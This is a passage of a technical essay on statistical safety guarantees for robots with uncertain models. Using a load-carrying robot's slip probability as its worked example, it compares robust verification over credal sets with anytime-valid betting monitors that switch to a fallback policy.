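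The bound holds for the whole procedure of collecting a log and acting on it. It isn't a probability for one particular log, because once the log exists, the set either contains the true model or doesn't. The engineers should therefore fix the rule before they see the data. For example, they can allow normal carrying only if the worst case is at most 0.009, and use the fallback otherwise. The total is then at most 0.01 at any site where slips are independent and p is constant. This rule requires an upper limit on p of at most about 0.021, slightly stricter than 0.0217.

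Delta, the probability that the set leaves out the true model, matters less over many runs because it applies only once, to the log. With a worst-case harm probability of 0.0034 per run, the probability of at least one harm in 100 runs at the same site is at most 0.001 + 0.29. But if the set leaves out the true model, the 0.0034 bound isn't guaranteed for any of the 100 runs.

### Changing from the nominal model to the true one

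The proof for test-and-switch assumes p = 0.01, but the robot may be working at a site where p is 0.03. To bound the harm there, the engineers must convert probabilities under the nominal model into probabilities under the true one, a step called a change of measure.

The record of a run lists whether the grip slipped at each step. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record so far under the true model (p = 0.03) divided by its probability under the nominal model (p = 0.01). Each slip multiplies this ratio by 3, and each clean step multiplies it by about 0.98. The betting test designed for p = 0.03 has the same payoff factors, so its wealth always equals the likelihood ratio.

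Now take all the records in which harm happens before the alarm or at the same step. Just before the harmful step, the wealth was below 1/alpha, since otherwise the alarm would already have sounded. The harmful step can multiply the wealth by at most L, the largest one-step ratio, which is 3 here. Each of these records is therefore at most L/alpha times as probable in reality as under the nominal model. Adding up the records gives

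P(harm up to the alarm) ≤ (L/alpha) × h₀,

where h₀ is the probability of harm under the nominal model.

*Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026), a paper on classification with language models, states the underlying identity for any event determined by the data collected by the time a test stops. *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules* (2024) uses the identity in the opposite direction to show that tests with limited error probabilities cannot decide arbitrarily fast, which means some exposure before the alarm is unavoidable.

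The bound also has to include harm after the alarm. If f is the highest probability of harm from the alarm onwards, the total is

P(harm in a run) ≤ (L/alpha) × h₀ + f.

The value of f needs its own proof. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) treats the fallback as a separately certified recovery policy and accepts an ordinary action only if it keeps the system safe and leaves the fallback feasible.

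Engineers who are worried about several alternatives can split the test's initial wealth into one bet on each. Polson and colleagues prove that a weighted average of valid tests is itself valid, so the alarm level still holds. However, if the true model's bet received a share w of the initial wealth, its likelihood ratio can reach 1/(w × alpha) before the alarm. The engineers must therefore divide the bound on harm up to the alarm by w. The Bayesian harm bounds depend on prior weight in the same way.

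The bound is useful for a machine with a very large safety margin under its nominal model. If h₀ is one in a million, L is 3 and alpha is 0.05, the probability of harm up to the alarm is at most 0.00006. With 100 equally weighted alternatives, the bound is still only 0.006.

For the carrying robot, the bound is too loose to help. The nominal harm is 0.001, so the bound is 60 × 0.001 = 0.06, before adding the fallback. At p = 0.03, the robot would cause harm in only 2.6% of runs without any monitor. The engineers could lower the bound to 0.0075 by raising alpha to about 0.4, but the robot might then go into the fallback needlessly in 40% of runs. They could also start with a better grip. At alpha = 0.05, the nominal slip probability would have to be about 0.004 for the bound to fall below 0.01.

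The bound is loose because it treats every harmful record as if the wealth had been close to 20 just before the harm. Under the nominal model, the wealth usually shrinks during a run, so three slips in a row late in a run typically leave it far below 20. A verifier that tracks the wealth along with the robot's state can compute a much tighter bound.

### How much harm comes before the alarm

A quicker estimate is the detection delay times the rate of harm, which is about (1 − p)p³ per step. The table uses the test designed for p = 0.03, with alpha = 0.05. The last column instead assumes a test designed for the true value of p.

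| Real slip probability p | Harm per run with no monitor | Estimated delay in steps | Estimated harm before the alarm | Change-of-measure bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.026 | 228 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 84 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 33 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

For this robot, larger errors in the model do more harm before the alarm, even though the test detects them sooner. As the grip worsens from p = 0.03 to p = 0.1, the delay before the alarm becomes seven times shorter, but the rate of harm becomes 34 times higher.

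These first-order estimates are somewhat too high, because slips that come close together also raise the wealth, so the alarm tends to come early in the runs that are heading for harm. Tracking the wealth from slip to slip gives about 0.004, 0.006 and 0.015. But lowering the load after the alarm adds 0.0018 at p = 0.03 and about 0.005 at p = 0.05. Altogether, harm is a little over 1% at p = 0.05, and the claim "at most 1%" holds only for p up to about 0.045.

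The monitor therefore roughly doubles the range of slip probabilities at which the robot meets its requirement, raising the upper limit from 0.0217 to 0.045. The test does not ensure that the real p lies within this range, so a valid end-to-end bound for test-and-switch must specify the set of environments in which it holds, as robust verification does.

*Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) states this explicitly for a test that can also stop and accept the null hypothesis. The probability of wrongly accepting it is guaranteed to be at most a chosen level only if the real shift in the monitored score is at least as large as a target the user sets. The carrying robot's bound instead needs an upper limit on the shift, because the robot's harm before the alarm is highest when the shift is large.

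### Harm that arrives with the first evidence

At p = 0.1, the robot's first three slips come in a row in 1% of runs. The test needs at least three slips to reach a wealth of 20, so in those runs it can raise the alarm only as the load drops. Better bets can't prevent these drops unless they trigger the alarm after two slips.

The clustered grip is worse. Even if the test raised its alarm at the first pair of consecutive slips and the fallback took over one step later, harm would occur in about 26% of runs, compared with 47% without a monitor.

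The extreme case is an event that has zero probability under the nominal model. Kurečka and colleagues' monitors raise an alarm as soon as one occurs, which is enough for detection. But L is then infinite, so the change-of-measure bound gives no guarantee. If the event is itself the harm, such as a shelf collapsing when the model doesn't include collapsing shelves, the alarm comes too late to prevent it.

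Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test whether a learned safety certificate still fits the observed motion. They stress that their monitor detects evidence against the certificate and doesn't predict harm. A run may move towards the unsafe region without triggering an alarm if its steps remain statistically consistent with the certificate.

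The robot example shows how far apart the two can be under a simpler monitor that Cao and colleagues use for comparison. This monitor raises the alarm when the certificate's value has grown since the start by a factor of 1/alpha, or 20 at alpha = 0.05. Suppose the certificate is the probability, under the nominal model, that the load drops before the end of the run. It starts at 0.001 and rises to 0.011 after two slips in a row, a factor of 11, which is too small to trigger the alarm. The third slip drops the load and takes the value to 1, so the alarm sounds only once the load has dropped.

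The engineers could make the test more sensitive early in the run by using an option from Cao and colleagues, in which the alarm threshold starts low and rises towards 1/alpha. With the impatient setting from their experiments, the robot's threshold would start at about 7.4 instead of 20, so two slips within the first 11 steps would be enough for an alarm. The guaranteed limit on false alarms would rise from 5% to about 14%. Cao and colleagues also show that a higher limit is unavoidable in general. If a threshold fixed in advance drops below 1/alpha at any step, some valid betting process will have a false-alarm probability above alpha.

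In a trial with a learned robot policy, connecting the monitors to a preset intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs and added an average of 0.43 milliseconds of computation per step. This is evidence that the method helps under the conditions tested, but it doesn't bound the harm under other conditions.

### Why alpha and delta are not interchangeable

Both designs can use the same tests, and in both a test can make two kinds of error. The consequences are reversed.

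| Design | The test rejects a true model | The test keeps a false model |
|---|---|---|
| Test-and-switch | The robot works slowly for no reason (probability at most alpha) | The robot carries on under a proof that doesn't apply |
| Robust verification | The proof leaves out the real environment (probability at most delta) | The robot may be more cautious than necessary |

Alpha limits lost work, while delta limits danger. An alpha of 0.05 is reasonable for the carrying robot, but a delta of 0.05 would be five times its total risk allowance. A builder who reads "95% guarantee" in a monitor's description should therefore check whether it refers to alpha or delta.

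A monitor can also have a valid alarm level and still be useless. Kurečka and colleagues give the example of a bet that always pays back exactly its stake. The bet is fair, so the monitor is valid at every alpha, but it never raises an alarm.

Reducing alpha even makes the robot more dangerous when the nominal model is wrong. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing alpha among episodes to limit false alarms over a whole deployment. With a total of 0.05 over 100 runs, each run gets 0.0005 and the threshold rises to 2,000. At p = 0.03, the delay then grows from 228 steps to about 580, and the first-order estimate of harm before the alarm from 0.006 to 0.015, so the robot misses a requirement it previously met at that site.

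The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the nominal model is true. Suppose one site in ten has a wet grip with p = 0.03, and the rest are dry. At a wet site, the test raises no alarm in the first 100 steps in about 77% of runs. Seeing no alarm in those steps therefore lowers the probability of a wet grip only from 10% to about 8%. A full run without an alarm lowers it to below 1%. These figures depend on the 10%, which can't be derived from alpha, and on the assumption that a wet grip has p = 0.03.

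### Drift since the engineers collected the data

The robust bound of 0.0044 applies to the grip conditions under which the log was recorded. If the grip gets wet afterwards, p = 0.03 gives a harm probability of 0.026, and delta does not cover this case. The engineers can add a term for the probability that the environment has changed, but even a 1% chance of a change uses up the whole allowance, and they rarely have the data to estimate that probability.

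They can also build a margin for drift into the credal set. The limit from the log is 0.0152, and the total stays within 1% for limits up to about 0.021, so the proof still holds if p increases by up to a third. A maintenance engineer can inspect the grip and judge a claim such as "the grip won't get more than a third worse before the next log".

Test-and-switch uses current data, so it should handle drift well. But if the grip gets wet at step 500, the run ends before the ordinary test detects the change, as described earlier, and the first-order estimate of harm is 0.013. Spreading the wealth over ten accounts reduces the estimate to 0.010 but raises the change-of-measure bound from 0.06 to 0.6, because each account has only a tenth of the wealth.

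Cao and colleagues reduce the erosion in a different way. Their test doesn't bet while the recent changes in the certificate's value add up to less than zero, so quiet periods cause little erosion. They also give observations less weight as they age. Otherwise, an earlier fall in the certificate's value could cancel out a recent rise, because the changes since the start add up to the difference between the current value and the first one. The drawback is that the test can't bet until there have been some recent bad steps.

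The risk can also change while every component stays the same. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a neural network's failure probability as an average over its operational profile, which is how often each input occurs in service. Suppose a network that detects slips misses 1% of them on dry loads and 10% on wet ones. If one load in ten is wet, it misses 1.9% of slips. If half of the loads are wet, the same network misses 5.5%. A proof for one site therefore cannot safely use an error rate measured at another.

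### A true model that nobody listed

Delta limits the probability that the data exclude the true model from the set. It gives no protection if the engineers left that model out from the start. With the clustered grip, a set containing only models that treat slips as independent can give a bound of 0.0044 while the real probability of harm is 0.47.

The engineers may be able to detect clustered slips from the log. With the clustered grip, about 15 of the 50 slips in a 5,000-step log would come right after another slip. If slips were independent, only about two in five such logs would contain any such pair. A test of independence before building the set would easily detect this clustering. Clustering would be harder to detect in the grip that slips with probability 0.08 after a slip, which produces about four such pairs and harms someone in nearly 6% of runs.

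If the true model is missing, test-and-switch's false-alarm limit still holds, but its harm bound does not. The harm bound relies on the wealth being at least w times the true model's likelihood ratio, and w is zero for a model without a bet. The theorem by Sinha and colleagues for recovery plans has the same gap for unrecorded kinds of fault.

Neither design can therefore give a numerical bound without assumptions about the environment. Robust verification requires engineers to write down the class of models first, so a reviewer can question it. In test-and-switch, the alternatives are built into the design of the bets, where a reviewer can easily overlook them.

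### Replanning and spending the same allowance twice

Engineers who update the credal set might use the full delta at each update, a mistake that Kueffner and colleagues found in most earlier work of this kind. If the robot's engineers recalculate the Poisson limit ten times with delta = 0.001 each time, the probability that at least one limit is wrong can approach 0.01, the entire risk allowance.

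Planning the ten calculations in advance solves this with only a small increase in the bound. With a delta of 0.0001 for each, the limit from the 5,000-step log rises from 0.0152 to about 0.0164, and the end-to-end bound rises from 0.0044 to 0.0053. If the engineers want to recalculate at any time, the averaging bets described earlier give a worst case of 0.0065 and an end-to-end bound of 0.0075. Both bounds meet the requirement.

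Engineers can also apply the full risk allowance more than once, as with the shields described earlier. Suppose the robot makes a new plan every 100 steps, and the verifier approves a plan if the risk from then on is at most 1%. Over ten plans, the probability of harm could reach nearly 10%. The verifier therefore has to subtract the risk already taken from the allowance for the rest of the run.

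In test-and-switch, replanning can change the claim being tested. Cao and colleagues keep the certificate and the policy fixed during an episode and retrain them only between episodes, so each test concerns one claim. If engineers replace the nominal model after an alarm, they also need a new proof and a new test that bets only on later data. Data used to choose a model will fit it better than fresh data would, so they can't test it fairly.

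### Estimating confidence in the assumptions

The bounds so far treat each assumption as either holding or not. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues instead estimate how likely a proof's assumptions are to hold at a given moment. They verify the system under explicit assumptions, build a monitor for each assumption that outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and combine these confidences into one for the whole proof.

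The monitors need to be calibrated, so that when one reports a confidence of 0.9, its assumption holds in 90% of cases. Ruchkin and colleagues measure the average and largest calibration errors. Overstated confidence is the error that matters for safety, and they measure it with a new quantity, the conservative calibration error, which is the largest amount by which the confidence exceeds the true probability that the assumption holds.

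Their end-to-end result is that if the combined confidence overstates the probability of the assumptions by at most e, it also overstates the probability of safety by at most e. This is because the proof shows that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so the system is safe at least as often as they hold. The carrying robot's proof allows some harm even when its assumptions hold, so its engineers would also have to subtract that harm.

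A bound on the average error in both directions also requires that the model account for most of the system's safe behaviour and that a violated assumption usually lead to harm. The assumption "p is exactly 0.01" fails the second requirement, because the robot is also safe at p = 0.015. "p is at most 0.0217" would be a better assumption to monitor.

Combining confidences is the difficult part. Suppose the robot's monitors report a confidence of 0.95 that p is low enough and 0.9 that slips are independent. If the two assumptions are unrelated, multiplying gives a combined confidence of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that, under their independence conditions and with perfectly calibrated monitors, a combined confidence of x guarantees only that both assumptions hold with probability at least x², here about 0.73. The guarantee is weaker than the product because monitors that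 are calibrated on average can still be inaccurate in a single report. The product can overstate the true probability by up to 0.25, or by 0.30 if each monitor may be off by 0.05.

Dependence between assumptions matters most for redundant parts. If each of two sensors works with probability 0.9 and the proof needs only one of them, assuming independence gives a confidence of 0.99. If the sensors always fail together because dirt disables both, the correct figure is 0.9.

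Ruchkin and colleagues tried several ways of combining two monitors on a simulated car climbing a hill and an underwater vehicle following a pipeline. The table shows how well each confidence figure matched the system's actual safety. A negative overstatement means the confidence was always too low.

| Confidence figure | Car: average error | Car: largest overstatement | Vehicle: average error | Vehicle: largest overstatement |
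|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Square of the product | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |

The product was better than either monitor alone. Logistic regression was usually better still, but it needs recordings of both monitors together. These figures are good enough to warn an operator, but an overstatement of 0.18 is far too large to support a claim of 1%, and even the negative values are estimates from a limited number of runs. Calibration assumes that future systems and environments come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so drift undermines it too.

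Bensalem and colleagues later argued that existing methods couldn't achieve provable guarantees for systems with learned components. They proposed analysing the components and the whole system separately, then working out how statistical guarantees carry over from one level to the next. Where verification before deployment is insufficient, they recommended using records of the system's operation to estimate how likely it is to run without failure over a period such as the next hour.

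*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) builds credal sets into the monitor itself, which judges risk at run time using a robust Markov model learned from data. The learned monitors provably converge to an ideal one, and in experiments they were more accurate and more cautious than the alternatives, especially those without a model. The convergence guarantee applies only as data accumulate, so engineers with a fixed amount of data would still need a separate bound on how much the monitor can overestimate safety.

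## Combining the two designs and choosing between them

Engineers can use both designs on one machine, because both can use the same log and betting tests. The combinations differ mainly in what the machine does while data are scarce.

### Testing the set that the proof covers

The simplest combination adds a monitor to robust verification. Engineers build a credal set from the log, verify the main policy against it, and verify the fallback against a wider set. At deployment, they start a fresh test whose bets are fair under every model in the credal set. The system switches to the fallback only when the test rejects the whole set.

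For the carrying robot, the log of 5,000 steps with 50 slips leaves every slip probability p up to 0.0152 in the credal set. A bet on p = 0.03 against the closest member of the set multiplies the wealth by 1.97 after a slip and by 0.985 after a clean step. If the grip is wet from the start of the test, the alarm comes after about 525 steps, more than twice the delay of the test against p = 0.01. The first-order estimate of the probability of harm before the alarm is 0.014, so the robot still misses its 1% requirement in that run. But if the grip stays wet for ten runs and the test continues from run to run, the probability of harm is below 2%, compared with about 23% without a test.

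This test also causes fewer unnecessary stops. Its wealth grows on average only if p is above about 0.0218, which happens to be almost exactly where normal carrying stops meeting the requirement. At p = 0.02, where the robot is still safe, more than half of runs with this test pass without an alarm, even if they never end, whereas the test of p = 0.01 will almost certainly stop the robot eventually.

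The engineers might instead test the larger set of all values of p up to 0.021, since normal carrying is safe enough at those values. If p were 0.03, the alarm would then take about 1,700 steps to sound. A longer log therefore improves the monitor as well as the proof, because it narrows the set that the test has to reject.

### Starting cautiously and relaxing

A system can also begin with a policy that is safe under the worst model in a broad class. Engineers collect data while the system runs, recompute the credal set at planned times, and permit a less cautious policy once that policy passes the safety check under every remaining model.

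The verifier can relax its restrictions in stages. Suppose the robot has carried slowly for 1,000 steps and slipped 10 times. At delta = 0.001 the limit on p is 0.0241, and a full run of normal carrying fails verification. But the verifier can approve a run in which the robot carries normally for the first 640 steps and slowly for the rest, since delta, the worst-case harm of the normal part and the risk of the slow part add up to just under 1%. That run does about as much work as 760 normal steps, compared with 333 for an all-slow run.

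Roboticists built a system of this kind well before the current interest in guaranteed safety. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017), Fisac and colleagues place a safety layer between an arbitrary learning algorithm and the machine it controls. The layer uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute the states from which some control keeps the machine safe under any disturbance within set limits. It overrides the learner only when the computed guarantee requires it, or when new observations reduce confidence in the guarantee. A Bayesian update refines the analysis as evidence arrives, making it somewhat less conservative than at the start.

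They tested it on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, using a safety analysis that modeled the drone as a single moving point. The drone learned a suitable controller by trial and error without crashing, and it retreated safely from a strong disturbance. This is encouraging evidence from a physical machine, but it doesn't show that the crash rate is small. Even 100 flights without a crash would leave a rate of nearly 3% possible at 95% confidence.

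*Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024) cites the framework alongside deep-learning methods for computing reachable states in systems with many variables. The train shield by Feng and colleagues, which has a parametric proof, also starts cautiously and becomes less restrictive as measurements tighten its limits.

### Monitoring until the set is narrow enough

The robot loses about 1,000 steps' worth of work at a new site because of the cautious start. Test-and-switch avoids most of that loss, so engineers may want to use it until the log has enough data for robust verification. However, test-and-switch's harm bound depends on an assumption about which environments are possible, and at a new site the engineers have little data to justify that assumption.

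They can solve this by verifying the monitored robot as a single policy against the wide set. Suppose the manufacturer's tests show that the grip never slips with a probability above 0.045, even when soaked. Normal carrying without a monitor fails badly against that set, because the harm at p = 0.045 is about 8% per run. Normal carrying with the test and the fallback just meets the 1% requirement across the whole set, as the earlier estimates of harm before the alarm indicate. The order of operations is then as follows:

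1. Verify the monitored policy against the wide set, and the fallback against a wider one.
2. Deploy the main policy with the test running, and log every step.
3. At a planned log length, build the narrower credal set and verify the main policy against it.
4. If it passes, replace the test of the nominal model with a test of the new set.

The robot's log reaches its planned length whatever the test does, because the sensors count slips in both modes. Most machines collect less data after they switch, for example because they have stopped moving. Their logs then end at a time that depends on the data, so the engineers need a set that stays valid at every moment.

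If nobody can justify a limit such as 0.045, the robot should start slowly.

### A worst-case policy beside a test

Wang and Si's staged schedule also runs a test beside a policy, but in their design an alarm is good news. They judge policies by long-run average reward. Each model in the credal set has a best achievable average, and the worst-case model is the one for which that best average, α*, is lowest. Their system plans for this model and tests it. If the test rejects the model, the real environment must allow a higher average than α*, and the learning algorithm takes over to find out how to achieve it.

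The test doesn't need a suspected alternative, because it averages bets over all possible transition probabilities.

A long-run average can hide a great deal of waste. A policy may idle for ever longer stretches and still have the best possible average, as long as the idle share of its time shrinks to zero. Wang and Si therefore define the transient value of a policy as

TV = min over models of lim inf (T → ∞) E[(r₀ − α*) + (r₁ − α*) + … + (r_{T−1} − α*)],

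where r is the reward at each step, between 0 and 1. The lim inf is the lowest level that the expected sum keeps returning to. A transient value of −5 means that, whichever model is true, the policy's expected total ends up no more than about 5 behind what α* per step would have earned.

A learning algorithm on its own keeps exploring, and its shortfall typically grows like √T. Ignoring constants, the shortfall is 1,000 after a million steps and 10,000 after a hundred million. Because it grows without limit, the transient value is minus infinity. Under Wang and Si's schedule, the transient value is of constant order, which means the shortfall always stays below a fixed number.

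Suppose stage j lasts 2ʲ steps and has an alarm level of 1/4ʲ. If the worst-case model is true, a false alarm wastes at most one stage, so the expected loss in stage j is at most 2ʲ/4ʲ = 1/2ʲ. These losses sum to at most 1 over all stages. The remaining loss comes from starting, or restarting after a false alarm, in an unfavourable state. It is at most 4/3 of the span, which is how much more total reward the policy can collect from the best starting state than from the worst. The expected shortfall therefore never exceeds 4/3 × span + 1. If another model is true, the detection delay grows in proportion to j while the stages double in length, so the learner soon controls nearly all of each stage. The total reward then exceeds α* per step by a growing margin.

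The credal set doesn't have to be rectangular, which is an advantage for systems with shared unknowns. But the true model must stay fixed, and there must be only one worst-case model. The worst-case policy must also keep visiting either every state or states where the other models behave differently from the worst-case one.

Wang and Si also describe a case in which every policy fails. A system starts at a fork with two actions, one leading to a good end state with a reward of 1 per step and the other to a bad end state with no reward. It can't leave either state. The credal set contains two models, which differ in which action leads where. A policy chosen with knowledge of the true model would get 1 per step, so α* is 1. But the system chooses only once, before it has any evidence, so learning can't help. A policy that always picks the same action gets nothing under one of the models, and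 one that tosses a fair coin gets 0.5 per step on average.

### Why the average-reward result does not give safety

Irreversible harm has the same structure as that fork. Wang and Si exclude such cases by assuming weak communication, which means that under every model in the set, the system can always get back to any state that matters in the long run. A robot that drops a load on someone can't get back to the state before the injury. Engineers could formally satisfy the assumption by treating the start of the next run as a return, but an injury would then count only as a step with a low reward. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, one injury lowers the total reward by at most 1, which the constant in the bound can absorb.

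The learner's exploration is the larger problem. Suppose it has to find out whether normal carrying is worthwhile with a wet grip, and judges by reward alone. It then learns of the danger only when an injury occurs. At p = 0.03, harm occurs in 2.6% of runs, so the first injury takes about 38 runs on average.

The worst-case policy also lacks a guarantee under the other models in the set. In the example of the cart with two ramps, the load position t lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the cart has time to slow down on only one ramp, which removes that ramp's risk. At t = 0.5 each ramp carries a risk of 0.05, so 0.05 remains whichever ramp the cart takes slowly. For any other t, the cart could slow down on the riskier ramp and face less risk. So t = 0.5 is the worst-case model, and slowing on the way up is one of the best policies under it. But if the load is actually at t = 0.2, the way down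 has a risk of 0.08, and the cart runs this higher risk until the test rejects t = 0.5, which may take many journeys.

For a dangerous machine, engineers must therefore verify the starting policy against the whole credal set, even if they replace the learner with a verified fallback. If they keep the learner, it should choose only among policies that have passed robust verification.

### Interval models as monitors

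*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* describes learned monitors that use a credal set to judge the current risk in systems whose sensors don't show the true state. Its example is an aircraft that approaches a runway and sees the ground traffic only through imperfect cameras. The monitor estimates the probability of a violation within the next few steps and raises an alarm if it is too high.

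The monitor uses an interval hidden Markov model, in which the states are hidden, the sensors give noisy information about them, and the transition probabilities lie within intervals. For each sequence of sensor readings, the monitor reports the highest risk under any model within the intervals, which it can compute in polynomial time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a vehicle on the runway is between 10% and 30%. The camera reports "clear" for 5% of occupied runways and 90% of empty ones. After one "clear" report, the probability of a vehicle falls to 0.6% if it started at 10%, and to 2.3% if it started at 30%. With a limit of 1%, a monitor that used only the lower figure would let the aircraft land, but the interval monitor would not. A second, independent "clear" report lowers the upper figure to about 0.1%, so the interval monitor would then allow the landing.

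If the intervals contain the true model, the monitor's risk estimate is never below that of a monitor that knows the true model. But the intervals come from an adapted version of the linearly updating method, which doesn't guarantee coverage, as seen in the robot's log. The procedure compares the learned model with further runs of the system and refines it where it performs badly. To state a risk, engineers would have to learn the intervals with a method that bounds the probability of missing the true model. They would still need to test the model, because this monitor reacts to dangerous situations, not to evidence that the intervals are wrong.

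### ARIA's plan for using both

Dalrymple asks for most of these parts in version 1.1 of his thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. He says the models should combine ordinary probabilities with "Knightian" uncertainty, the kind that credal sets represent. One of the verification methods he lists searches for the worst way to resolve the Knightian uncertainty. He also says people must be able to audit the models, since every guarantee rests on them.

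The run-time checks should focus on the propositions that the safety proof uses. An unfamiliar crate colour doesn't matter for the carrying robot, because its proof doesn't involve colour. Dalrymple also wants a backup policy that takes over when verification of the main policy fails. The backup should satisfy the specification in a wider variety of situations than the main policy, but may perform worse.

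The backup policy belonged to Technical Area 2, the programme's machine-learning part. In its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, ARIA planned for one team to work on that area from early 2026 to the end of 2027, but it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, Dalrymple said he had thought it more likely than not that no team would win, because he had come to expect many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon without dedicated funding. ARIA's programme page lists the area as cancelled.

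The agency has moved the effort to Technical Area 1, which develops the tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It wants to turn these tools into open infrastructure and, according to an earlier copy of the page, will probably apply them first to cybersecurity and microelectronics.

Dalrymple's reasoning is plausible for writing proofs and code. It is weaker for fallbacks on physical machines, because a more capable AI system can't deduce from general knowledge how often a particular grip slips on a particular site, so someone still has to collect the 1,500 steps.

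### A decision procedure

A builder can choose a design by answering five questions in order.

1. Can people undo the harm? If they can, a limit on the total loss is enough, and the system may explore as Wang and Si's does. If they can't, the engineers need a limit on the probability of harm, and the system must not learn by causing it.
2. Is there a fallback that is safe under every plausible model, including those that would set off the alarm, and can the system reach it in time? Without one, an alarm achieves little, so the main policy must pass robust verification by itself. If it doesn't pass, the system shouldn't run.
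3. Does evidence come before harm? For each plausible model, multiply the detection delay by the rate of harm and add the risk of switching. Test-and-switch can cover the models for which the total fits the allowance. The engineers have to rule out the others with data or a physical argument, or verify the main policy against them.
4. How much data exist? Compute the worst case from the current log, and estimate how long a log the proof would need. If that is short compared with the job, start with the cautious policy. If it is long, monitor the main policy in the meantime, provided that the answers so far allow it.
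5. Do several states share an unknown? Check this before collecting more data. If the unknown makes one part of the task safer and another more dangerous, a rectangular analysis exaggerates the risk, and splitting the unknown's range may give a proof from the existing log.

The table lists answers to the questions for the carrying robot and for the quadrotor that Fisac and colleagues flew. The answers for the quadrotor are partly inferred from the general design.

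| Question | Carrying robot | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Can people undo the harm? | No | Yes in an empty laboratory, no above a crowd |
| Safe fallback? | Slow carrying, for independent slips with p up to 0.1 | The reachability controller, for disturbances within the assumed limits |
| Evidence before harm? | Usually, for p up to 0.045, but not for clustered slips | Yes, if a disturbance shows in the motion while there is still room to retreat |
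| Data? | 5,000 logged steps, or none at a new site | Few at first, then many per flight |
| Shared unknowns? | Yes, but a higher p is worse in every state | Probably, since a steady wind acts in many states |

For the robot with the log, the engineers should use robust verification and add a test of the verified set. Test-and-switch can't cover clustered slips, so they must check the log for pairs before they deploy the robot. They should also keep counting pairs during operation, in case the grip changes. If that count raises an alarm, the robot should put the load down and stop, because slow carrying hasn't been proven safe for clustered slips. At a new site without a log, the robot can carry normally under a monitor if the engineers can justify the limit of 0.045. Otherwise, it should carry slowly until the log is long enough.

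For the quadrotor in a laboratory, the answers favour starting cautiously, relaxing as data comes in, and switching to the fallback when confidence is lost. Fisac and colleagues chose that design. Above a crowd, the same vehicle would need a bound on disturbances with a stated coverage error, and a verified crash probability within the allowance. Its crash-free test flights wouldn't provide either.
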